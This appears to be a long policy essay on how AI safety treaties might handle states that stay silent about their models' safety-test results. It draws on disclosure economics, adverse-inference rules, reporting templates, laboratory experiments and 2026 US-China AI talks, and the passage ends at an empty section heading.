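# Adverse-inference rules and mandatory reporting templates in AI treaty design

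## What a state's silence about its safety tests can mean

Governments that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence by treaty need to know how one another's most capable models behave. Much of this knowledge comes from safety tests, in which a developer or a government institute checks whether a model will, for instance, help a user to make a pathogen, break into a computer network or evade human supervision. A treaty could require its parties to share the results, but it would then also need a provision for results that a party doesn't share. Domestic law and older treaties offer two main devices: a rule for how to interpret silence, and a standard form that a party must complete for every test. No known AI treaty contains either.

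Suppose a state has a new frontier model (one at or near the limit of what current systems can do) and sends a rival government a summary of its tests. The summary gives results on cyberattack and deception but doesn't mention biological weapons. There are at least three possible explanations for the omission.

A state that doesn't report a safety test may have run it, disliked the result and withheld it. In that case, someone in its government knows the result, and a rival state could in principle learn it.

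A state may also be silent because it ran the test but the records no longer exist. Lawyers call it spoliation when a party destroys, alters or loses evidence it had a duty to keep. An official may have ordered the deletion, or a contractor may have wiped a server on schedule. Either way, the state can no longer prove what the result was, even if it was good and the state now wants to show it.

A state may also be silent because nobody ran the test, in which case pressure to disclose will not produce a result. A rival may still infer something, since a government that expected good news had a reason to run the test, but that inference is about the government's expectations and only indirectly about the model.

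A state may be silent because it is withholding a result, because it destroyed the records, or because nobody ran the test. These cases look the same from the outside but call for different remedies. Demanding the file can bring out a withheld result, but it does nothing about destroyed records unless an earlier rule required the state to keep them. If nobody ran the test, the only direct remedy is a duty to run specified tests, which is a much heavier obligation than a duty to report the tests a state chose to run.

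### Why a withheld result should come out anyway

According to a well-known argument, a bad result should be hard to hide even without a treaty rule. The economist Sanford Grossman applied it to a seller who knows more about the goods than his customers do in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom published a version the same year. In this process, which economists call unraveling, each party with a better result than the silent group's average discloses it, until only the worst result remains undisclosed.

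Suppose a safety test scores a model's risk at 10, 50 or 90, each equally likely, with lower scores being safer. If every state keeps its score secret, a rival can only assume the average, 50. A state that scored 10 then looks five times as dangerous as it is, so it publishes. The rival now knows that a silent state scored 50 or 90, and assumes the average of those, 70. A state that scored 50 therefore publishes too. Only a state that scored 90 has nothing to gain by publishing, but the rival can then infer its score from its silence.

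The result does not depend on the order of these steps. A state can always publish its number and be believed, so it will not stay silent if the rival would then assume a higher risk than the true one. The risk the rival assumes from silence therefore cannot exceed the true risk of any silent state. A rival who is right on average also takes that risk to be the mean of the silent group. A mean can be at or below every number in a group only if all the numbers are equal, so all silent states must have the same result. That result must be 90, because a state at 90 would join any silent group that the rival assumed to be at 10 or 50. Grossman's proof starts from the same observation about prices, that a seller never accepts less than his true quality would fetch.

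The same logic applies to partial disclosures, which are probably more realistic. In Grossman's example, a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Likewise, if a state certifies only that its risk is "below 60", a rival should treat it as a 50, since a state at 10 would have said so.

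This argument depends on several conditions, the first of which is that the results can be verified. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, and a diamond seller can promise to take the stone back if an impartial party finds it lighter than he claimed, so Grossman could set lying aside. A government cannot easily rerun a rival's test on a model that the rival keeps under guard, and it has no equivalent of the diamond buyer's refund. If a false number is safe to report, a state under pressure to break its silence can report one.

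The inference also requires that disclosure be easy and harmless for the state. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take years of medical training to explain to the patient. In the AI case, a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon may itself help someone with that weapon, and it shows a competitor what the model can do. If a state at 10 withholds its result for such reasons, others can no longer infer from any state's silence that its result was bad.

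Readers also have to be sceptical, meaning they assume the worst that is consistent with what a party has disclosed. And they have to agree with the disclosing party on which results count as good. Grossman ranks qualities by what customers will pay for them, so a seller always wants to appear to have the highest quality. Most states would presumably want their models to look safe, but a government that wants its adversary to fear its cyber capabilities may not want that on tests of those capabilities.

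The remaining assumption is that everyone knows the test was run, just as Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Suppose instead that the rival is unsure. Of six states, three never ran the test, and the other three ran it and got 10, 50 and 90, where a higher score is worse. As far as anyone can tell, an untested model is average, so it counts as 50. If all six states are silent, the rival assumes each is at 50. The state at 10 therefore publishes its result, which raises the average of the other five to 58. The state at 50 then publishes too, which raises the average of the remaining four (three untested states and the one at 90) to 60. Disclosure stops there, because the untested states have nothing to publish and the state at 90 benefits from silence, since it is assumed to be at 60. A state with a score of 70 would keep quiet too. The state with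 the bad result does not have to lie, or even claim that it ran no test, as long as its rival cannot rule that out.

### Three rules and the silences they cover

If the assumptions all held, a treaty would need no rule about silence. Grossman asked what a law that compels disclosure adds to a law against lying, and found that for his seller it adds very little. The rules can therefore be justified only where the assumptions fail, and each of the three main candidates addresses a different failure.

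An adverse presumption is a rule, set in advance, that silence counts as an unfavourable result unless the silent party proves otherwise. In an adverse inference, a court or tribunal instead concludes from the facts of a particular case that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt that party. The practice began in the courts, but a presumption written into a treaty applies without any case-by-case judgement. In the example with six states, it would move the official reading of silence from 60 to 90, whatever the rival privately believed.

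Presuming that an undisclosed result is a 90, the worst score, addresses withheld results, because a state with a 90 no longer gains by hiding it and a state with a better result gains by disclosing it. The presumption also covers destroyed records, though harshly, since a state that lost the proof of a good result cannot rebut it and is treated as a 90. Whether it covers tests that nobody ran depends on the drafting. If it applies to every test on an agreed list, an untested model counts as a 90, and the state has good reason to test because no result can be worse. The presumption then works as a duty to test. If it applies only to tests that a state is known to have run, the state can avoid it by not testing, which leaves it with a reading of 50. Testing and disclosing would give it 10, 50 or 90, which also averages 50, but the state would have to pay for the test and accept a one-in-three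 chance of a 90 on the record. Its only reason to test would be to learn the result, which a responsible government should want to do.

A reporting template is a form with required fields that a party must complete for every test covered by the agreement. Its main contribution is to make gaps visible. A missing test on biological weapons would not show in a free-form summary, but on a form it leaves a blank field that the rival can ask about. A template can also require a nil return, a signed statement that there is nothing to report. This makes it somewhat safer to assume that everyone knows whether a test took place, because a state hiding a result would have to sign a false statement. Doing so is a bigger step than saying nothing, though how much bigger depends on the chance that someone finds out.

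The template helps with destroyed records mostly when a state files it soon after the test, because a copy is then outside the state's control and the later loss of the original matters less. But the template doesn't require a state to run tests, so a state that runs none and signs a nil return every quarter has fully complied. Developers also run the same test many times, on different versions of a model and with different settings, so a state could call nine bad attempts preparation and report only the tenth. To prevent this, the template needs to define a test run (one execution of a defined test on a defined version of a model), and the agreement has to specify where a run begins and ends.

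An omission penalty is a sanction for leaving out a test or a field that a party had to report. A state that would lose something by revealing a result may still reveal it if the penalty is large enough, and discovery likely enough, that it expects to lose more by leaving the result out. The penalty can also cover destroyed records if the agreement imposes a duty to keep them. But a state that ran no test has omitted nothing, so the penalty falls only on states that tested, which is the source of the worry about the whole approach.

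A safety test is useful to the state that runs it, but strict reporting rules also make it a liability, because the state must hand each result to a rival or be penalised for hiding it. A government can respond by disclosing what it finds. It can also run fewer tests, run vaguer ones, or stop tests before they produce a result that would count as a run. Economists have modelled this choice formally. The two responses can occur together and are hard to tell apart, since a rise in the share of tests reported might reflect candour or might only mean that states had stopped running the tests they expected to fail. The question about adverse presumptions, templates and penalties is therefore whether they restore the disclosure that unraveling theory predicts or reduce the testing on which any disclosure depends. Because there is no AI treaty to observe, the evidence has to come from economic theory,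 laboratory experiments, disclosure duties in other industries, courts, and arms control.

### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the most obvious place for such rules, but they are a long way from having any. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was ready to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

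Even notifying another state of AI incidents depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The problem would be worse for test results. An incident often has a victim, who may notice it and complain, but a test inside a laboratory may leave no sign visible to outsiders. Where companies do the testing, a government that has no right to their results may be silent because it does not know them.

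The closest the talks have come to testing is a remark by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange would concern methods, and two governments can compare how they test for biological risk without either revealing any model's scores. It would have some value as a first step, since a reporting template needs tests that both sides define in the same way. But as of mid-November even the incident channel was not yet working, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to the Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

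Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relayed from Xinhua, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on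 AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing.

Nothing that the US or Chinese government has made public about their AI dialogue, the incident channel or the guardrails includes a duty to report test results, or any rule on what a failure to report them would mean. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, and that the natural next topic is what developers must do before releasing a powerful system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but there is no confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*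 (2026) reported that a White House announcement of 3 December set dates for American AI companies to hire external auditors. Those dates fall under a domestic accord that has no connection with the Chinese talks.

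## What economic models predict about disclosure rules and testing

A government with an untested AI model faces much the same choice as a firm that can pay for a test of how dangerous its product is. Economists have studied the firm's choice since the early 1980s, mostly to decide whether the law should make sellers publish what they know. In an early paper, *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed, counterintuitively, that a seller will test the product and publish the result if he is free to keep quiet, but might not test it if disclosure is mandatory.

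In Bar-Gill and Porat's (2017) model in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a duty to disclose can discourage sellers from testing, even though testing is free, because of how buyers interpret silence. When a seller is allowed to hide bad results, he can't convince buyers that he never tested, since a seller hiding bad results would say the same. Buyers assume the worst, so he may as well test. But if the law requires him to publish whatever he finds, and buyers trust the law to work, they conclude from his silence that he hasn't tested. He can then avoid their worst assumption by not testing.

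### How a duty to disclose lowers the value of a test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out how much a test is worth to a firm under each rule. Each firm in their model sells a product that may harm its buyers, with expected harm h. The firm doesn't know h at first but can learn it by paying for a test, which costs some firms more than others. A firm that has tested can prove its result, for instance through a reputable independent body. Buyers can't see h or whether the firm has tested. In the basic version, nobody compensates them for harm, so they pay less for a product they think is riskier, and the firm's profit π(h) falls as h rises.

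Under mandatory disclosure, buyers take a silent firm to be untested. They expect the average harm, E(h), and the firm earns π(E(h)). A firm that tests must publish, so it earns π(h) whatever h turns out to be, which averages E(π(h)). The value of the test to the firm is the difference:

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

The value of testing is positive because a firm that knows h can set a better price. If demand is linear, profit depends on the square of how far h falls below some maximum. Suppose h is 10, 50 or 90 with equal probability and profit is (100 − h)²/100. A firm that tests earns 81, 25 or 1, an average of 35.7, while a firm that does not test earns 25. The test is worth 10.7, so a firm will not run it if it costs more than that.

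Now suppose firms may keep quiet, and half of them test. Those that find a harm of 10 or 50 publish it, and those that find 90 stay silent, as untested firms do. Buyers expect a harm of 60 from a silent firm, as rivals did in the earlier six-state example, and such a firm earns 16. The test is worth the extra profit from publishing a favourable result, averaged over all results. In Polinsky and Shavell's notation, this is the integral of [π(h) − π(E(h|N))]f(h) over every h below E(h|N), where E(h|N) is the harm buyers expect from a silent firm and f(h) is the probability density of h. Here a 10 adds 65, a 50 adds 9 and a 90 adds nothing, so the average is 24.7.

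Letting firms stay silent more than doubles the value of the test, for two reasons. A firm that tests can hide a result of 90 and earn 16 instead of 1, which is worth 5 on average. A firm that doesn't test earns 16 instead of the 25 it would earn under mandatory disclosure, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. This adds another 9 to the value of testing. In these figures, the suspicion of untested firms encourages testing more than the chance to hide a bad result does.

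Voluntary disclosure isn't necessarily better for society. Buyers can't identify the 90s, so some of them buy products they should avoid. They are also too wary of untested products, which they treat as a 60 when the true average is 50. But more firms test, and some of them find and publish good news. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and say they found no appealing way to describe when each one is.

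The tradeoff looks worse for a safety treaty than for consumers. The voluntary rule adds only disclosures of good results, while a rival most needs to know about bad ones, such as the 90. On the other hand, a government that secretly finds a 90 can fix its AI model. Polinsky and Shavell omit this benefit because a firm in their economic model can't use what it learns to make its product safer.

An earlier paper by Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. It found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. Both this paper and Polinsky and Shavell's imply that the duty reduces testing, but they differ on whether the lost tests were worth running. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, Shavell's earlier result depends on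 the seller having all the bargaining power. Such a seller can charge for whatever the information is worth to the buyer, so he runs every worthwhile test even when he must publish the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms usually can't collect the whole benefit (with linear demand they get half), so they tend to test too little under mandatory disclosure. States are probably more like these firms than like Shavell's seller, because much of the benefit of a safety test goes to other countries, which don't pay for it.

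All of this matters only if the government can't just order the tests. Polinsky and Shavell remark that if it could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make disclosure mandatory, since the duty to disclose could no longer discourage anyone from testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. A duty to test AI models would have similar gaps, and mandatory disclosure could still discourage developers from running any test outside the agreed list.

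### One example under four rules

A version for states can be simpler. An AI model's risk is again 10, 50 or 90, equally likely, and the state doesn't know which until it runs a test, which costs 10. For now, the state's loss is only the risk that rivals attribute to the model plus the cost of any test.

**Free silence.** Suppose a treaty has no rule about silence and no state tests, so rivals assume every state is a 50. One state then tests in secret. If the result is 10, it publishes and saves 40. If the result is 50, publishing changes nothing. If the result is 90, it stays silent and rivals still assume it is a 50. The average gain is 13.3, which is more than the test costs, so at least some states will test. As more do, the silent group contains more hidden 90s, rivals think worse of silent states, and the remaining states have more reason to test. Once all states test, only those with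 a 90 stay silent, so everyone can infer their results. Rivals would also treat an untested state as a 90, which is 40 worse than the average result, so each state prefers to pay for the test.

At higher costs, the outcome depends on what states expect of one another. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that all firms test when tests are cheap and none do when tests are expensive. At moderate costs, which in the present example means between 13.3 and 40, both outcomes are stable. If a test costs 25 and nobody else tests, a state gains only 13.3 from a secret test, so testing isn't worthwhile. If everyone else tests, a test saves the state 40, so it is worthwhile. The tipping point comes when 70% of states test and rivals read silence as 67.5. If more states than that test, the rest gain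 by joining them, and if fewer do, those that test drop out. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a similar pair of outcomes for a firm that sells tests for an upfront fee. In one, nobody pays for the test and the market treats silence as "no news".

**Mandatory reporting with perfect enforcement.** Every state must now report every test, and none can hide one. Rivals know that a silent state hasn't tested, so they read its silence as 50, the average test result. Testing therefore gains a state nothing, and nobody tests at any price. Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives zero here, compared with 10.7 for the firm, because the state's loss rises linearly with its risk and it has no price to adjust.

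Treaty drafters could make disclosure mandatory without intending to. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a buyer who asks a silent seller whether the seller investigated and got bad news. If the law forces the seller to answer truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A state answers the same question when it signs a nil return.

Letting rivals see who tests may be enough to discourage testing, even if they never see the results. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares a sender who gathers evidence in secret with one whom the receiver can watch. The receiver never does better by watching, because a sender under observation gathers no useful evidence. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) similarly finds that a seller whose choice of test is public would rather not take a costly one. In the treaty example, rivals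 treat a state as a 50 if they can see it hasn't tested, and as a 90 if they can see it tested but didn't disclose the result, so a test again gains nothing. This is a problem for reporting templates, whose main attraction is that they show which tests took place.

But perfect enforcement is a strong assumption between states. Polinsky and Shavell justify a weaker version of this assumption by citing the powers of a domestic government, which can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions. They assume that a private auditor, who lacks these powers, can't discover whether a firm has information about its product. A rival state's position is much closer to the auditor's than to a domestic government's.

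Suppose instead that a state expects an omission penalty of 20 for hiding a test, perhaps because it has a one-in-five chance of a sanction worth 100. If nobody else tests, a secret test still saves 40 when the result is 10. A state whose result is 90 will hide it, since 50 plus the penalty is only 70, but it is then 20 worse off than if it had never tested. The average gain falls to 6.7, which is less than the test costs, so it can now be stable for no state to test.

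An outcome in which everyone tests can also be stable. Suppose nearly all states test. If every state with a 90 admitted it, rivals would take silence to mean "untested" and count it as 50, so a state with a 90 would again do better by hiding it. Some states with a 90 therefore hide it, just enough of them that rivals count silence as 70. At that point, a state with a 90 loses 90 whether it hides the result or admits it. An untested state loses 70, while a state that tests loses 60 on average, including the cost of testing, so states keep testing.

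The penalty halves both thresholds under free silence, from 13.3 to 6.7 and from 40 to 20. An expected penalty of 40 would reduce both to zero, as under perfect enforcement. A higher penalty thus leads states to disclose more of the results they have but makes them less willing to test. Bar-Gill and Porat credit a 2017 paper by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye with treating voluntary and mandatory disclosure as two ends of a range, which lawmakers can move along by changing the damages for non-disclosure.

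**An adverse presumption.** Under the final rule, rivals must treat a silent state as a 90, whatever the reason for its silence. A state that doesn't test loses 90 and one that does loses 50 on average, so testing is worthwhile at any cost below 40, regardless of what other states do. At a cost of 10, the presumption changes nothing, because every state already tests under free silence. It matters at costs between 13.3 and 40, where free silence allows two outcomes and the presumption removes the one in which no state tests. Above 40, no state tests, and rivals treat every state as a 90 although the true average is 50.

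| Rule | Gain from a test if nobody else tests | No-testing can last if a test costs | All-testing can last if a test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free silence | 13.3 | more than 13.3 | less than 40 |
| Mandatory reporting, perfect enforcement | 0 | anything | nothing |
| Expected penalty of 20 for a hidden test | 6.7 | more than 6.7 | less than 20 |
| Silence counts as 90 | 40 | more than 40 | less than 40 |

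Each state loses 60 on average when all of them test and 50 when none do, because here a test only shifts suspicion from some states to others and costs money. Golding finds the same for buyers who don't mind risk: testing brings no social gain, and the outcome without tests is preferable. This creates a political difficulty. If tests had no other benefit, the states drafting a treaty would share an interest in mandatory reporting, because it looks strict but stops them all from testing.

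### Benefits and costs that the example leaves out

This example omits the value to a state of learning about its own AI model. If the state values that knowledge at 15, a test that costs 10 is worth running under all four rules, so no tests are lost. Polinsky and Shavell describe a comparable case in which firms must compensate buyers for all the harm their products do. Buyers then don't care about the risk, and disclosure rules make no difference, but firms still have a reason to test because they want to know their own costs. A government whose citizens would be the first victims of an accident is partly in this position, but it has less to gain from learning about harms that would fall mainly on other countries.

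States also differ in how much they already know, whereas the example assumes they start equally ignorant. Bar-Gill and Porat imagine a seller who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose any survey, she may prefer not to order one. Sellers who expect good news do order surveys, to set themselves apart. When the purpose of a survey is to find damage so that it can be repaired, some of the wrong sellers investigate, and some who should investigate don't.

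The same thing can happen in the treaty example. Suppose half the states have reason to think their model is a 10 or a 50, and the other half think theirs is a 50 or a 90. Under mandatory reporting with perfect enforcement, the hopeful states test, because an expected 30 plus the test's cost of 10 is better than being taken for a 50. Rivals then assume the silent states average 70. The fearful states still don't test, because testing would bring their expected total to 80. Rivals can tell that these states are worse than average, but nobody, including their own governments, learns which of them have a 90. An adverse presumption would treat every silent state as a 90. The fearful states would then test, since 80 is better than 90, but only if a test cost less than 20.

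A state that expects its test results to become public also has a reason to build a safer model. Golding considers firms that could pay to improve their products but won't, because buyers can't see the improvement. In his numerical example, mandatory testing gives firms a reason to improve their products and leaves society better off by 1/32 (in units where quality varies by at most 1). But if the cost of a test rises from 13/64 to 1/4, the gain becomes a loss of 1/64.

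Some states may not be able to test at a reasonable price. DeMarzo and colleagues find that when testing costs differ, sellers who can test cheaply profit at the expense of those who can't. Under the presumption, a state for which a test would cost 60 accepts being treated as a 90 instead of testing, although its model is on average a 50. It may lack a secure laboratory or biologists. Golding raises the possibility of a subsidy in place of a mandate, and a modest one works in the treaty example. If tests cost 25 and a common fund pays 12, the remaining 13 is below the threshold of 13.3. No-testing is then no longer an equilibrium under free silence, so the treaty needs no presumption.

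### Excuses, and whether rivals will hold to a presumption

In the earlier example with six states, the one with a 90 could pass for one that had never tested. Dye set out the basic model of this excuse in 1985. In Golding's version, all firms test, but a test is sometimes inconclusive, and buyers can't check whether it was. If quality is evenly spread and the chance of an inconclusive test is p, firms withhold the worst √p/(1 + √p) of their conclusive results. They withhold the worst third when p is 25%, and still withhold the worst 9% when p is only 1%. Golding notes that people usually detect a firm that exaggerates its quality but rarely detect one that falsely claims not to know it.

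An adverse presumption makes it useless for a state to claim that it hasn't tested, but it requires rivals to treat silence as a sign of a bad result, which they may not believe. This conflict disappears if testing costs every state less than 40. Every state then tests, only those with a result of 90 have a reason to stay silent, and the presumption is correct.

The presumption is harder to sustain when some states can't test. Suppose a test costs 25 and 40% of states can't run one. The other 60% all test, and a third of those get a 90 and don't disclose it. The silent states then have an average risk of 63.3, which rivals can work out. If rivals act on that average, a test gains a state only 22.2, less than it costs, so states stop testing and the average risk of silent states returns to 50. The presumption works only if rivals treat silent states as a 90, even though they know this is nearly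 27 above the true average.

An adversary might be glad to draw an adverse inference against a state that withholds information, but an ally, or a country that wants to buy the state's model, has strong reason to make an exception. An adverse-inference rule is therefore likely to last longer if it triggers an automatic consequence than if it only prescribes what governments should believe.

Recent theory gives some reason to expect rivals to drift towards lenient readings of silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study a manager whose cost of disclosing is unknown to investors. They treat a manager with no information as one whose cost is infinite, so Dye's model is a special case of theirs. Their model can have several equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing course), some with harsher readings of silence than others. To choose among these,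 they let the manager propose a rational interpretation of her own silence. This selects the most lenient equilibrium, so full disclosure survives only if it was the sole equilibrium to begin with. They don't model the decision to test, so their result applies to testing only by analogy. But at testing costs between 13.3 and 40, free silence also permits both a harsh reading and a lenient one, and states would surely argue for the lenient one.

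Bertomeu and colleagues also show that unraveling can occur even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that even a party with poor news would rather pay to disclose it. This could apply to tests for catastrophic risks, where the worst result is far worse than a merely bad one, if rivals think the worst result is reasonably likely.

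Unraveling also fails if the party that discloses never gains by revealing everything. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) give the example of a buyer who proves exactly what a good is worth to her. The seller then charges that amount, so she gains nothing from the purchase. Similarly, when one side in a policy negotiation makes an offer and the other can only accept or veto it, a side with the veto that reveals exactly what it wants gets an offer it barely prefers to the status quo. Ali and colleagues show that almost any degree of disclosure, from full to none, can be an equilibrium in such settings. A state that revealed its exact test results might likewise face demands that left it barely willing to stay in the treaty. The four-rule example excludes this possibility by assuming that a lower attributed risk is always better.

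Sceptical rivals might read silence harshly by themselves, but binding them to a presumption by treaty can still matter a great deal when the sender must decide whether to test as well as whether to disclose. In the example, only this commitment rules out no-testing at costs between 13.3 and 40. Ali and colleagues mention research in which the receiver gains nothing from committing in advance to a response, but DeMarzo and colleagues point out that in some of that work the sender already has the evidence and only chooses whether to show it.

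### Weak tests, repeated tests and when to ask for new ones

A state under pressure to test can still choose an easy test. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who picks a test in secret and may claim that it gave no result. They find that the seller chooses the test that makes silence look worst. If the market expected any other test, the seller could secretly switch to this one, publish good results and hide bad ones. The market would then judge the hidden results too favorably because it had the wrong test in mind. The seller can't gain this way if the market already expects the test that makes silence look worst.

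This principle favours accurate tests over noisy ones, but only up to a point, because the value of silence depends only on which results the seller hides. Suppose a state runs a pass/fail test that a 10 and a 50 both pass. Rivals take a pass to mean 30 and a fail to mean 90. The average is still 50, so the state loses nothing by running the cruder test and will prefer it if it is cheaper, but rivals can no longer tell a 10 from a 50. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that sellers set the pass mark too low, and that a regulator could make prices more informative by raising it. Products that only just pass would then be grouped with the failures, which are closer to them in quality than the best products are. Whitmeyer and Zhang also predict crude tests, for a different reason. When finer evidence costs more, the sender in their model learns only whether the news is good or bad and pays to certify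 only good news.

An adverse presumption could make this worse if the treaty doesn't specify the tests. A state that only needs to avoid silence could run a test that every model passes. Rivals would learn nothing from the result and go back to assuming 50, but the state would have escaped the presumed 90 with almost no effort. A very strict test, however, can limit how many states disclose results. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator who wants to maximize the information reaching the market prefers a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would choose, because more sellers then get certified. A treaty that required a very strict test might get excellent results from three countries and none from the others.

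States can also run a test many times and report only the best attempt. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, a preliminary paper, examines a rule under which nobody may reveal a result without revealing all earlier ones. A sender can still hide results by leaving out everything after a chosen point. In Lou's example, a professor who wants a pay rise has to convince his dean that his research is good. If the dean could watch, the professor would choose an assessment that bad research passes three times in eight. If the professor ran that assessment in private, the dean would distrust a pass, because the professor could then try a tougher assessment and report it only if it went well. To be believed, the professor needs a first assessment so strict that he would not want to try another, and in the example bad research passes it only one time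 in sixteen. Lou finds that the sender reveals essentially all information in equilibrium. A reporting template that covered every run in order could have a similar effect, as long as states could not secretly run tests before the first reported one.

A treaty must also settle how often to ask for new results, because a model's risk can change as its developer updates it. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses liver transplants in the United States as its motivating example. Transplant centres must recertify the condition of the most critically ill patients every seven days, and that of other patients at intervals of up to a year. They may also send updates in between. Centres promptly report changes that move a patient up the queue, but they hold back changes that would move a patient down until recertification is due.

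In one model, an authority that hasn't asked for a test can't tell whether an agent has no evidence or is withholding it. An agent who can test easily will therefore test anyway and submit only the results that help him. After a report that favours the agent, the authority's best response is often to ask for more evidence, which it would have no reason to do if it could trust him. For AI tests, this would mean asking the states that had just reported good results for new ones first. Those states would probably complain, since a fixed timetable looks fairer, but a state that has reported a good result has little reason to volunteer a worse one for its next version.

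## Laboratory experiments on how people read silence

Most of the models discussed so far assume that a rival who sees no test result can work out how bad the hidden results are likely to be. If governments do this unaided, a treaty needs a rule about silence much less. Economists have tested this assumption in the laboratory since the 1980s. They pay people, usually students, to play a game in which one player knows something and the other has to guess it.

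### A game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used about the simplest version possible. One player, the sender, privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender can show it to the other player, the receiver, or say nothing, but can't show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the true number, while senders earn more the higher the guess, whatever the true number is. A high number is therefore good news, unlike a high risk score in the earlier examples. Subjects played for cash through computer terminals, and the instructions asked them not to talk.

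This game meets the conditions for unraveling far better than any AI test would. Disclosure is free and always truthful, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen a number. In theory, the receiver should infer from silence that the number is 1.

Instead, senders disclosed their good numbers and withheld their bad ones. Jin and colleagues also asked both players what they believed. On average, senders were right about how receivers would guess, and how much they withheld was closely related to those beliefs. Receivers' guesses also fitted their stated beliefs, so they weren't just guessing carelessly. Many thought the hidden numbers were better than they were.

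*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) used a similar game as the baseline for a further experiment. Senders disclosed a 1 or a 2 only 16.5% of the time, and disclosed 57.2% of numbers overall. If the five numbers came up equally often, senders must have disclosed about 84% of the 3s, 4s and 5s, and the numbers they hid must have averaged roughly 2. But receivers who saw no number guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if they had inferred nothing from the sender's silence.

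With receivers like these, senders benefit from hiding a low number. A sender who shows a 2 gets a guess of 2, and one who hides it gets a guess of about 3. A government that made the same mistake would treat a model with a missing biological-weapons result as average, even though the developers with the worst results had the most reason to leave the field blank. An adverse presumption could correct this without changing anyone's beliefs, as long as it made the consequences of silence worse for the developer. The senders in the experiment judged the receivers well, so they would presumably have noticed such a change in consequences.

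### Learning from mistakes

Players get better with practice if they find out how they did. Farina and Leccese report that when Jin and colleagues gave subjects feedback, the gap between behaviour and theory tended to disappear as subjects learned. In two older experiments, by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) and by King and Wallin (1991), unraveling was incomplete mainly because receivers were unsophisticated, and it also became more complete with experience. Learning may have a similar effect outside the laboratory, since Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) found that it increased disclosure in the streetcar industry of the 1890s.

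Jin and colleagues concluded that market forces may fail to close the information gap unless buyers receive "fast and precise feedback about mistakes after each transaction" (quoted in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*).

Governments rarely get such feedback about each other's AI models. A state that gives a silent rival the benefit of the doubt may never learn the hidden score. If it does, perhaps through a leak or an accident, that may be years later, and the state will have had one round of practice, where a laboratory subject has many. Experience with other kinds of secrets might help, but it is unclear how well it carries over.

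Readers might also draw better inferences if they were told how often senders hide each kind of result. In a 2015 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues reported that giving receivers the disclosure rate for each score improved their inferences. The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat this claim, so I would not rely heavily on it.

A treaty body would also struggle to compile such rates, since it would have to know the hidden results to calculate how often states hid them.

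### Blank fields, vague answers and excuses

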